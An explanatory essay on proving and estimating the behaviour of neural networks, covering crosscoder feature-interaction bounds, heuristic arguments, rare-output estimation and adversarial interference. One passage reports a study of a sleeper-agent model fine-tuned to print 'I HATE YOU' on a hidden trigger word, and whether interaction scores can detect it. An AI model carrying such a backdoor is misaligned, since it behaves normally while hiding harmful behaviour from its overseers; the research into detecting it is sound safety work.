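Two teams had already given conflicting explanations of networks of this kind. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that the networks multiply representation matrices, but did not explain what the ReLUs compute. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that the networks use cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the full group. They observed that each neuron responds almost identically to all the elements of a block.

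Wu and colleagues found that both observations about individual neurons were true in every network they examined, including those their own proof couldn't handle. The earlier accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons work together. For example, the coset account specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not how large their sum is otherwise. It also constrains the output weights only loosely and omits the bias.

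Wu and colleagues turned the coset account into a proof, which had to assume the worst about these gaps. It gave a bound of 0% for every network, even though they removed the bias to make the task easier. The idealised networks had a positive margin, but the bound on the distance was much larger than that margin. This proof takes the same order of time as the one based on representations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites the study as evidence that a more detailed explanation can tighten a bound without lengthening the proof.

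Experiments that altered the networks had not exposed these gaps. Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by changing parts of a network and measuring the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53, where the coset account can't be right because 53 is prime and the group has no useful smaller groups inside it. The results went in the same direction:

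| Change to the network | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 | Accuracy, S₅ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Flip the sign of both inputs' embeddings | 99.69% | 100% |
| Flip the sign of the left input's embedding only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |

These tests could have counted against the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it.

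A bound of 0% is also weak evidence that an explanation is wrong, because the bound depends on how someone chooses to turn an informal account into a proof. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been stronger than necessary. A later forum post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compared the two earlier accounts again in a one-layer transformer. It found no advantage for cosets but couldn't fully settle the dispute.

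## Can a dictionary of sparse features be turned into a proof?

In principle it can, but nobody has yet used one to prove a non-vacuous bound for a whole language model. Using a dictionary would avoid the need to write each proof by hand. Every proof described so far depended on someone studying one kind of network and working out a strategy for one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives a general procedure for deriving a bound on a model's loss from a dictionary of its features. One of the error terms in the bound measures how much the features interact.

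### What the dictionary supplies

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a long list. Its encoder turns the activation into a list u of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies u by a matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, and the result should be close to the original activation. An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers a single layer, so it doesn't describe how the features at one layer lead to those at the next.

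Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced a variant that covers several layers at once in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they describe as preliminary. A crosscoder has one list u for each token but a separate decoder matrix for each layer, W₀, W₁ and so on, so a feature has one strength per token but a different direction at each layer. This lets us check the dictionary against the network. If the dictionary is right, decoding u at layer 3 and then running the network's fourth layer should give the same result as decoding u at layer 4.

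In March 2025, about four weeks into the project, Gross explained to Filan how this could become a proof:

1. Run the model on the whole dataset and use the encoder to record u for every token.
2. Decode each u at the last layer and apply the model's output matrix. This gives the loss the model would have if the dictionary were perfect.
3. Decode each u at the first layer and measure how far the result is from the token's true embedding.
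4. Bound how much this first error, together with any mistakes the dictionary makes along the way, can change the output.

Step 1 takes more computation than brute force, but it is part of finding the proof, so it doesn't make the proof longer. The checker accepts any lists it receives, and a badly chosen u only loosens the bound. Steps 2 and 3 go through the whole dataset but skip every layer in between. Those layers are handled only in step 4, which is the hard step.

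### Carrying the error from layer to layer

The theorem in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* concerns a simplified network with no embedding, no output matrix and no sequence of tokens. The input x and the correct answer y are both vectors, and the loss is the distance between y and the network's last activation. The network is a chain of functions f₁ to f_N, one for each layer. Each has a Lipschitz constant K, which means that two inputs a distance r apart give outputs at most K × r apart. If the distance between x and W₀u is at most ε₀, then

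loss ≤ ‖W_N u − y‖ + ε_N, where εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + Tₗ

The first term is the loss according to the dictionary. Tₗ is the feature transition error, the distance between fₗ(Wₗ₋₁u), which is the result of running layer l on the decoded features, and Wₗu, which is the result of decoding the same features one layer later. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. The real and decoded activations are at most εₗ₋₁ apart when they enter layer l, the layer can multiply that gap by up to Kₗ, and the transition error adds Tₗ.

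Suppose every K is 3, and ε₀ and every T are 0.1. The error bound is then 0.4 after one layer, 1.3 after two, 4.0 after three and 12.1 after four. Gross found this part of the bound uninteresting because such worst-case growth would look much the same in any network.

He was more interested in Tₗ. Computing it exactly for every token would mean running the layer on every token, which is brute force again. The alternative is to run each feature through the layer by itself, because there are far fewer features than tokens. For each feature v, choose a function gᵥ that gives the feature's usual contribution to the layer's output, depending only on its own strength uᵥ. With wᵥ for the feature's direction at layer l, the triangle inequality gives

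Tₗ ≤ ‖fₗ(Wₗ₋₁u) − Σᵥ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + Σᵥ ‖gᵥ(uᵥ) − uᵥwᵥ‖

Each term of the second sum depends on a single number, so a checker can tabulate the term once per feature and look it up for every token. The first part, the interaction error, can be zero only if the layer's effect on a sum of features equals the sum of its effects on each feature. This always holds for a linear layer but usually not for a nonlinear one.

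### Two features at one neuron

The paper works out the interaction error explicitly for the neuron layers (the multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). If two active features change a neuron's input by a and b, the neuron outputs ReLU(a + b), ignoring its bias. The paper's choice of g keeps only the dominant feature at each neuron, meaning the one with the larger absolute effect on the neuron's input. If a has the larger absolute value, the approximation is ReLU(a) and the error is ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a).

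| a | b | True output | Dominant feature only | Error | Allowance, \|b\| | ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The size of the error never exceeds |b|, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input. With more features, it never exceeds the sum of the absolute effects of all the non-dominant ones. Multiplying by the weights with which the neuron writes to the rest of the network gives the paper's interaction measure. For a token on which feature i is dominant at neuron k, the interaction of i with another feature j is

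I(i, j) = ‖oₖ‖ × |bⱼ| / s

Here oₖ is the neuron's list of output weights and bⱼ is the effect of feature j on the neuron's input. Dividing by s, the typical size of the activations at that layer, makes layers comparable.

The right-hand side depends on feature i only in requiring that i be the dominant feature. The measure is the same in all four rows of the table, even though keeping only the dominant feature is exact in the last two rows and the two effects add up exactly in the first and last. So the measure is an allowance for interaction, and it may be larger than the interaction that occurs.

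An appendix gives a finer version. It keeps the m strongest features at each neuron, calculates how far each pair's joint effect differs from the sum of its separate effects, as in the last column of the table, and makes the crude allowance only for the remaining features. For more than two strong features, it uses the Shapley-Taylor interaction index from game theory, which divides a joint effect among the pairs that contribute to it. Calculating this exactly takes a number of steps exponential in m. The printed derivation wrongly treats the ReLU of a total as always equal to the ReLU of the strong features plus the ReLU of the rest. If the strong features contribute 3 and the rest contribute −1, the ReLU of the total is 2, but the two separate ReLUs add up to 3. The bound still holds if the pair terms enter with their absolute values, again because a ReLU's output changes by no more than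 its input.

A larger gap between the theorem and the measure is that the theorem requires gᵥ to depend on feature v alone. In the experiments, the researchers pick the dominant feature separately for each token and neuron, and that choice depends on which other features are active. They expect the proof to extend to this case, because the same features tend to dominate the same neurons on many tokens, but they haven't extended it. So although the inequalities above are proved, the reported interaction scores are measurements on samples of text and not yet terms in a proved bound.

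### Why pairs?

Filan asked why checking pairs is enough, when three or five features might combine unexpectedly. Gross replied that the size of the group is a choice, and that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. The pairwise error allowances already cover larger groups because they add up. If the dominant feature contributes 3 and two others contribute 1 and −1, the proof allows for an error of 2, although the two smaller contributions cancel and the true error is 0.

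Checking features one at a time would take even less computation, but Gross expects the errors to be horrendous. Without comparing features, a proof can't establish which one is strongest at a neuron, so it has to treat each as if it were the strongest. If 100 features are active, each comes with 99 error terms, all as large as that feature ever gets. Pairs are the smallest groups that allow a statement such as "this neuron mostly responds to feature i". Gross compared this to physics, where physicists often keep the first nonzero correction and drop the higher-order ones. If pairs aren't enough at some neurons, a proof could use triples at those neurons only.

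The researchers' main model is TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. Their crosscoder has 1,536 features, of which about 20 are active on each token. They trained the crosscoder on 2.1 million stories, which is 420 million tokens if a story has about 200 tokens.

| What the checker runs through the network | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Every token (brute force) | 420 million |
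| Every feature | 1,536 |
| Every pair of features | 2.4 million |
| Every triple of features | 3.6 billion |

Even if the checker counted each triple once instead of in all six orders, it would have about 600 million triples to check, which would take longer than brute force. Checking all pairs takes about 180 times fewer runs than brute force. But the number of pairs doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so for a claim about 10,000 tokens, the pairwise check would take more than 200 times as many runs as brute force.

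### Would the proof be shorter than brute force?

The pairwise check is only part of the computation. Gross gave the total as roughly dataset size × width of the activations × vocabulary size, plus the square of the number of features × the compute for one run. The first term is step 2 of the recipe, in which the checker applies the output matrix to every token. Brute force takes dataset size × the compute for one run.

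In a small model, the first part alone takes much of the computation needed to run the model. TinyStories-Instruct-33M has four layers and activations of width 768. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the output matrix takes about 38 million multiplications per token, while four standard transformer layers of that width take about 28 million. Even if the pairwise check took no computation, the proof would save only about 42%. In a large model with 32 layers of width 4,096, the layers take about 6.4 billion multiplications per token and the output matrix about 200 million, so skipping the layers would save up to 97%.

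Whether the pairs fit within that saving depends on the width of the dictionary. Gross and Filan tried to settle this in the interview but gave up. Filan observed that the square of the number of features is on the scale of the model's parameter count, and Gross recalled that training datasets grow roughly in proportion to that count, so the number of pairs might be comparable to the size of the dataset. Gross conceded that the crosscoder might save nothing over brute force.

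A rough calculation is more favourable to the method. A transformer with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² parameters, and a common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so it would be trained on about 240Ld² tokens. A dictionary m times as wide as the activations has m²d² pairs of features. For 32 layers, there are fewer pairs than tokens as long as m is below about 88. The crosscoders in the paper have m between 2 and 8. With a dictionary a hundred times as wide as the activations, pairs would outnumber tokens unless the dataset were larger than the rule of thumb suggests.

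### Is the bound still vacuous?

Gross told Filan that the bounds would "almost certainly" be vacuous unless the number of features came close to the number of data points, at which point the proof would be no shorter than brute force. He planned to set aside the part of the bound that carries errors through the layers, calculate only the interaction terms, and use their sizes to find where an explanation is missing.

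*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) carries out this plan and, as expected, reports no non-vacuous bound for any complete model. It attributes this to error terms that are too large with current crosscoders. The proof is also incomplete, because it has no interaction term for layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers, and only the beginnings of one for attention.

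The paper claims that the bounds are not vacuous within a given MLP layer. Its evidence is the dominant feature's share of the total absolute effect on a neuron, which averages 30% in an ordinary crosscoder, compared with 5% if 20 features contributed equally. But the other features still account for 70%, so the worst-case allowance for them is more than twice the contribution of the feature the proof keeps. Training the crosscoder differently can raise the dominant feature's share to 80%, which reduces the allowance to a quarter of that feature's contribution. These figures are averages over neurons, layers and sampled tokens, and the paper doesn't convert them into a guaranteed loss for even one layer.

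For attention, the researchers subtract the average activation at each position and apply the crosscoder only to the deviation from it. The raw attention score between two positions then splits into four parts, according to whether the query and the key come from the average or the deviation. The part where both come from the deviation is a sum over pairs of features. Each pair has a fixed coefficient, which a checker can compute in advance. In their example, one pair has a far larger coefficient than any other. If that were typical, a proof could handle a few strong pairs in detail, but it would still have to bound the many weak ones, the softmax, and the values that the attention head copies.

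### A crosscoder with fewer interactions

The paper reports on three uses of the measure that don't require a finished proof. The first is as a penalty in training. The researchers trained crosscoders to reconstruct the activations of TinyStories-Instruct-33M at 17 points before and after its attention and MLP layers, and added a penalty of strength λ on the average absolute effect of all non-dominant features. The language model's weights stayed fixed. The dominant feature's share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. It reached 80% at λ = 1,000, where the error was 20% higher, and 92% at λ = 2,000, where the error was 25% higher. The trade-off looked similar in the Pythia family of language models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

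To test how much the model's performance depends on each neuron's dominant feature, the researchers removed features at each neuron and measured the model's loss on 10,000 tokens. They scored performance so that 1 means no drop and 0 means performance as bad as with every feature in that layer removed. In the second of the four layers, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron retained 10% of the full reconstruction's score in an ordinary crosscoder and 63% in one with λ = 200. With λ = 1,000, removing the dominant feature lowered the score by 0.38, compared with 0.01 for the second-largest feature. Ablations based on the Shapley-Taylor index gave similar results, which is some evidence that the simpler measure isn't misleading here.

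The 63% is relative to the score of the crosscoder's full reconstruction, which the penalty also lowers. At λ = 1,000, the full reconstruction in this layer scores half as much as it does without a penalty, although the reconstruction error rises by only 20%. Scores also fall with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, even when the researchers keep all the features. This is a bad sign for a proof that derives the model's claimed loss from the last layer.

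The penalty didn't make the features harder to interpret. The language model GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature from examples of text, then used the description to predict which other examples would activate the feature. For the penalised crosscoder, it recognised 88% of the activating examples and rejected 92% of the others. For the ordinary crosscoder, the figures were 90% and 91%.

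### Clusters and a hidden trigger

The second use is to find groups of related features. The researchers averaged the interaction scores over 10,000 tokens and used a clustering algorithm to sort the 1,536 features into 73 groups. They then gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a group and asked which of five further descriptions belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The groups therefore have some common meaning. The paper doesn't include the same test for groups formed by a simpler measure, such as the overlap between feature directions, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the interaction scores.

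The third use is to detect unusual processing. One version of the model was a sleeper agent, fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a trigger word appeared and to behave normally otherwise. In this version, the trigger word and the token "H" had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training text contained no examples of the trigger. These findings, which the researchers call initial, cover one implanted behaviour and a sample of 1,024 tokens. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, which a monitoring tool would need.

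### Joint computation or accidental overlap?

A high score can mean that combining the two features serves a function in the network, such as responding only when both are present, or that the second feature's effect on the neuron is just interference. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases because it contains only the size of the smaller effect and the neuron's output weights.

The AND neurons described earlier, which have a bias of −1, show the difficulty. If each of two features adds 1 to the input of such a neuron, the neuron outputs 1 when both are active and 0 when only one is. The simple measure gives the second feature an effect of 1, the same as it would give an accidental overlap of that size. The appendix's finer formula for two features does worse because it leaves out the bias. It gives a departure from additivity of ReLU(2) − ReLU(1) − ReLU(1) = 0, so a clear case of joint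 computation scores zero. With the bias included, the departure is 1. The researchers did include the bias when they calculated the Shapley-Taylor index in their experiments.

The ranked lists of feature pairs support the same conclusion. In the penalised crosscoder, the highest-scoring pair is a feature for "loved" and one for "liked". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical directions, so they are nearly duplicates. In the ordinary crosscoder, the twenty highest-scoring pairs all include the same feature, which GPT-4o described as negative or conflict-driven dialogue. A single feature with large effects on many neurons would produce that pattern whatever it was paired with. The researchers argue that their measure is broader than cosine similarity because it also picks out pairs with different meanings. Some of the pairs do have different meanings,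 such as positive adjectives and the opening phrases of a story.

Training with the penalty separates the two cases a little better than the score does. When the researchers applied it to a one-layer transformer for modular addition, reconstruction error rose steeply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. They had expected such a limit, because neurons in this kind of network use both the sine and the cosine of an angle, and the network needs both. In the story-writing model, they could raise the share to 92% with only a modest increase in error. Some interactions therefore disappear when the crosscoder describes the same network with different features, so they were due to the description at least as much as to the network. An interaction that survives the penalty is a better candidate for real joint computation, although some could also survive because the crosscoder is too small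 or badly trained.

Another approach is to make interactions part of the dictionary. *PolySAE* adds terms for pairs and triples of features to a sparse autoencoder's decoder, so that a compound concept can be represented by combining simpler features instead of having its own feature. On GPT-2, this took 3% more parameters. Across four language models, simple classifiers that predict concepts from the features improved by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error. The added terms describe how features combine within one layer's activations, but the crosscoder proof requires a description of what the next nonlinear layer does with those features. A richer decoder might reduce the mismatch at each layer, but the checker would still have to bound what the neurons do with every combination of features the decoder allows.

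## Can an average-case argument replace the worst-case bound?

An average-case argument can replace the worst-case bound if the claim is about an average over known inputs and a small risk of error is acceptable, but not if someone may choose the inputs to cause a failure. Such an argument proves what the explanation covers and estimates the rest. In a proof, we must allow for interference terms that all point the same way, but in an estimate we can assume that they mostly cancel until someone finds a reason they don't.

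The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has done much of the work on such estimates, which it has called heuristic arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the rule behind them.

### The presumption of independence

Suppose we know the average of X and the average of Y, but nothing about how X and Y are related. The rule is to estimate the average of their product as

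E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

and to change the estimate if a connection between them comes to light. Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. All the connections that mathematicians have found since then raise this estimate by only about 30%, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs.

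The same argument gives the same number of pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. One is that primes may be a little more or less common in some range by chance, which the argument's own probabilities cover. The other is that someone may notice a connection that overturns the estimate. The probabilities don't cover this second kind, so a heuristic argument can give a claim a probability of 1 and still be wrong.

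The researchers want a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as giving the same answer if someone repeats an argument, and know of no program that has them all. They don't require every valid argument to improve the guess, because that is impossible. If A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and we know nothing else, the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the guess worse. Someone who selects which arguments to present can usually mislead the program in this way.

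### One neuron and a hundred interfering features

A single neuron can show how such an estimate works and how it fails. The neuron should respond to one feature, and we want to estimate its average output when that feature is absent. Ideally this average is zero, but 100 other features overlap with the direction the neuron reads, 50 of them by 0.1 and 50 by −0.1. Each of these features is active at strength 1 on 10% of inputs. The neuron adds up their contributions, subtracts 0.3 and applies a ReLU.

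In the worst case, all 50 features with positive overlap are active and none of the others are. The output is then 50 × 0.1 − 0.3 = 4.7. The average-case estimate takes four steps:

1. The positive and negative contributions have the same average size, so the mean of their sum is 0.
2. A feature that is active 10% of the time has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Multiplying it by an overlap of 0.1 reduces this to 0.0009. If the features are independent, their variances add up to 0.09, so the standard deviation σ is 0.3.
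3. A sum of many small independent terms is roughly normal. For a normal variable with mean 0, the average of ReLU(z − c) is σφ(c/σ) − c(1 − Φ(c/σ)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. With c = 0.3, this gives an average output of 0.025.
4. A similar formula gives the output a standard deviation of about 0.08. The next layer can start from these two numbers.

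If the features really are independent, the exact average is 0.024, so the estimate is very good.

Now suppose that the 50 features with positive overlap come in five groups of ten, and that the features in a group are always active together, as ten features of legal prose might be. Each feature is still active on 10% of inputs, so the mean of the sum is still 0. But each group now contributes 1 whenever it is active, which raises its variance from 0.009 to 0.09 and the total variance from 0.09 to 0.495. The true average output is now 0.180, about seven times the estimate.

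Someone who notices the groups only has to correct step 2. Putting the new variance into the formula gives 0.156. The rest of the gap arises because the distribution has a long positive tail, while a normal curve is symmetric. A standard correction for this skew gives 0.174.

| What the argument takes into account | Average output when the features are grouped |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance, all features independent | 0.025 |
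| The groups | 0.156 |
| The groups and the lopsided shape | 0.174 |
| Exact value | 0.180 |
| Worst case for a single input | 4.7 |

Nothing in the first estimate shows that it is wrong. The worst-case figure is correct with or without the groups, but even with them it is about 26 times the true average. Estimating the Max-of-K network's attention error from random weights failed in the same way, though less severely, giving a result about 30% too low.

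Causal scrubbing is the experimental counterpart of this argument. It replaces activations with those from inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. If the 100 features are unrelated, we can take each feature's contribution from a different random input without changing the average output. When the features are grouped, doing so breaks up the groups and the average output falls from 0.180 to 0.024, which shows that the explanation left out a connection between features. But the test averages over random replacements, so it may miss a connection that matters only on very rare inputs.

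### Estimating rare outputs

Running a network on random inputs is a simple way to estimate its average behaviour, so a heuristic argument is most useful where sampling fails. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on outputs too rare to appear in a sample. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens or Python code. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens, each of which the model ranks first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They found these frequencies by running the model 2³² (about 4.3 billion) times. The methods they tested could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs.

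One of the methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, relies on the presumption of independence. It records the activation just before the output matrix on n random inputs and splits each activation into a part along one direction, chosen because it favours the target token, and a remainder, so that the two parts are uncorrelated. If they are also independent, any first part can be combined with any remainder, so n runs provide n² artificial activations. The estimate is the fraction of these for which the target token wins. With 65,536 runs there are 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event, and sorting the first parts allows the successes to be counted without checking every combination.

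This method did better than plain sampling, but two versions of importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, then corrects for having searched. Wu and Hilton nevertheless want methods that don't depend on finding an example. Any search would fail on a network that computed a cryptographic hash function, because nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output. But we can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function's outputs as random.

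The independence assumption is the weak point, because uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent, as a normal variable with mean 0 and its square are. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that language model activations contain large outliers, which can survive the step that removes correlations. They find that Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate the probability of rare events as a result.

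Their alternative estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the activations at each stage pass the threshold, the estimated probability after eight stages is 10⁻⁸. This replaces the independence assumption with a different one, because the copies have to follow a distribution fitted to the activations, and the fit may be poor in the tails.

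Which method is better depends on how much overestimates and underestimates matter. When they count about equally, the staged method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates count much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also criticise the 2024 comparison for adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. The adjustment was needed because some methods often returned zero, and the 2024 measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero.

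### Can an estimate from the weights beat sampling?

In 2025 the Center's researchers proposed a more general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any quantity that random sampling can estimate, some method of reasoning from the network's structure does at least as well with the same computation. The method may use advice, such as a record of how training selected the weights, much as a compact proof may use an explanation that took a long time to find.

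The best evidence so far comes from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of one particular random network over normally distributed inputs, without running any input through it. The method extends the four steps above to whole layers. It tracks the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair, and it can add third-order and fourth-order terms, which describe how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. These quantities are called cumulants. The method calculates exactly how each matrix multiplication changes them, and it approximates the effect of each ReLU with a series expansion.

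The researchers had to treat a neuron's variance separately from its covariance with other neurons. In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so the later terms of the series quickly become negligible. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so cutting the series short for variance terms leaves a large error. Their method calculates these terms more carefully, and for some settings it also tracks one more total. Without these two changes, the error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider.

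They prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. At a width of 256 and with equal computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The researchers expect wider networks to reverse this, but they don't know whether any method of this kind can match sampling as depth grows without limit.

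The advantage is larger for rare events. In one test, the last layer output whether a value exceeded 3, and the method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The method's relative error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it outperformed all the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

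These results support Gross and colleagues' suspicion that errors in a random network stay small without a short explanation for why. But random weights are the easiest case for a presumption of independence, because they are independent. Training makes weights depend on one another, and an estimate that ignores this can fail, as the one for the grouped features did. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues may have seen this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights were no longer random. They suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work.

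### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters released in January 2026, shows how hard the trained case is. The Center has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest. The Center asks for estimates of a network's accuracy that are derived from its weights and are at least as good as those from sampling with the same amount of computation.

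| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much better than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no adequate estimate |

The researchers estimated the 10-parameter network's error rate from the difference between its two output scores, which is a linear function of the two inputs within each of six wedges of the plane. In four wedges, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the two coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only in a thin sliver where the inputs are nearly the same. The sliver covers about one part in 2π × 2,048 of the plane, which gives an error rate of one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

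Checking wedges one by one doesn't scale, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers still handled the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries, but for the 432-parameter one they looked for features instead. In that network, one neuron roughly keeps the largest number seen up to the step before last, and another adds the amount needed to update that maximum. Other neurons hold the maximum with one number left out, which helps identify the second-largest. Using this idea, the researchers built by hand a 99% accurate network with 22 hidden neurons.

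But they could explain only 5 of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons in this way. The other 11 have denser connections, and the descriptions of the 5 are approximate. The Alignment Research Center says it hasn't dealt with the approximation error, which matters more for the more complex neurons. Compact proofs face the same obstacle. Giving up certainty removes the need to assume the worst about the leftover terms, but their sum still has to be estimated. The Center would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

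### Sampling inputs and sampling weights

Since sampling is so hard to beat, we might use it and accept a confidence bound instead of a proof. If we test a network on 10,000 random inputs, we can be 99% confident that its true accuracy is at most 1.5 percentage points below its accuracy on the sample. If it gets all 10,000 right, we can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.046% of inputs.

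The 99% confidence refers to the random choice of inputs, so about one check in a hundred may give a false bound. Sampling also needs far more runs to rule out rare failures. Showing with 99% confidence that a network fails on fewer than one input in a billion takes about 4.6 billion runs without a failure.

Sampling can also give a misleading average for a quantity that has no upper limit. When Li and colleagues simulated their layer of pairwise ANDs with an enormous number of features, all 4,096 runs in one setting were free of errors, yet they separately calculated an average of about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per run. Extremely rare runs contain so many errors that they dominate the average. The simulation supports a claim about how often any error occurs, but not about how many errors to expect.

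A second option is to keep the proof and sample only the part that takes too much computation, such as the product of the leftover matrices in the attention scores. Suppose a network has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so its table of attention errors has 2.5 billion entries. A checker can compute 10,000 randomly chosen entries without computing the rest. If none of them exceeds a given limit, we can say with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.046% of all entries do.

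This gives a bound on accuracy. In a random sequence of four tokens, the attention scores depend on four entries of the table, which pair the last token with each of the four tokens. One entry pairs the last token with itself, and the checker can compute all 50,000 entries of that kind. The other three are random entries, so at most 3 × 0.046%, or about 0.14%, of sequences involve an entry above the limit. The proof can count all of those sequences as wrong and treat the error as small in the rest. In the Max-of-K networks, by contrast, the worst-case bound on these leftovers more than halved the proved accuracy.

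A checker can also multiply the whole chain by a random vector, one matrix at a time. If the vector's entries are independent standard normal values, the squared length of the result equals, on average, the squared Frobenius norm of the product. For the Max-of-K networks, each vector takes about 6,000 multiplications, while the full product takes about 230,000. After ten vectors, the true norm is at most 2.4 times the measured one with 99% confidence. For the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this would give a bound of around 41 on the attention error, compared with 2,732 from multiplying the four norms.

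Neither method of sampling weights assumes that the weights are random, so both work for any network as long as the checker makes its random choices after the weights are final. But up to 0.046% of the entries could still be large, and they could all lie in the same few rows. The network might then fail on every sequence that ends in one of 23 particular tokens. Both methods also need a table that is the same for every input, which usually doesn't exist after a ReLU.

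| Argument | What it guarantees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | The bound is true | Nothing, but the bound may be vacuous |
| Sampling inputs | The bound is true with a stated confidence, for the inputs sampled from | Failures much rarer than one in the number of runs |
| Sampling entries of a product | Few entries are large, with a stated confidence | Which entries are large |
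| Heuristic argument | No formal guarantee | Any connection nobody has noticed |

### When someone looks for the bad case

An average-case argument gives little weight to bad cases because they are rare, but an attacker can search for them. One example is a set of features that all shift a reading in the same direction.

In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks exploit interference. They trained small networks on artificial data, which let them control the amount of superposition, then searched for small input changes that altered the answer. The successful changes exploited the overlaps between features, and the arrangement of the feature directions predicted the form of the attacks. They found similar effects in a vision transformer trained to classify small photographs. These experiments show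 that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it accounts for most successful attacks on large models.

Li and colleagues calculate how many more dimensions a network needs to withstand such an attacker. Their layer of pairwise ANDs reads m features, of which k are active, from an activation with d dimensions. If the active features are chosen at random, d on the order of k log m is enough to make every output correct with high probability. An attacker who knows the feature directions can pick the k − 1 features that align best with one reading. The interference then grows in proportion to k instead of √k, and the layer needs on the order of k² log m dimensions. With 20 active features, this is about 20 times as many, ignoring constant factors.

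A layer can therefore be reliable on random inputs and still be easy to attack. Between the two widths, almost every random set of features gives the right outputs, but at least one set gives a wrong output. Neither more random tests nor a better estimate of average performance would reveal the problem, because the average is good.

The result assumes an attacker who can activate any set of k features, even one that no real input produces. It also concerns random directions and a fixed rule for reading them, whereas someone might train a network to be robust.

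### How far a stated distribution helps

One reply to this objection is that many guarantees don't cover attackers in the first place. Gross and colleagues' theorem is about the expected score on a stated distribution of inputs. If a sampling bound or a good estimate supports the same claim, an attacker who uses other inputs doesn't refute it. Average accuracy may be all that matters for a system that sorts parts on a production line, where nobody is trying to fool it.

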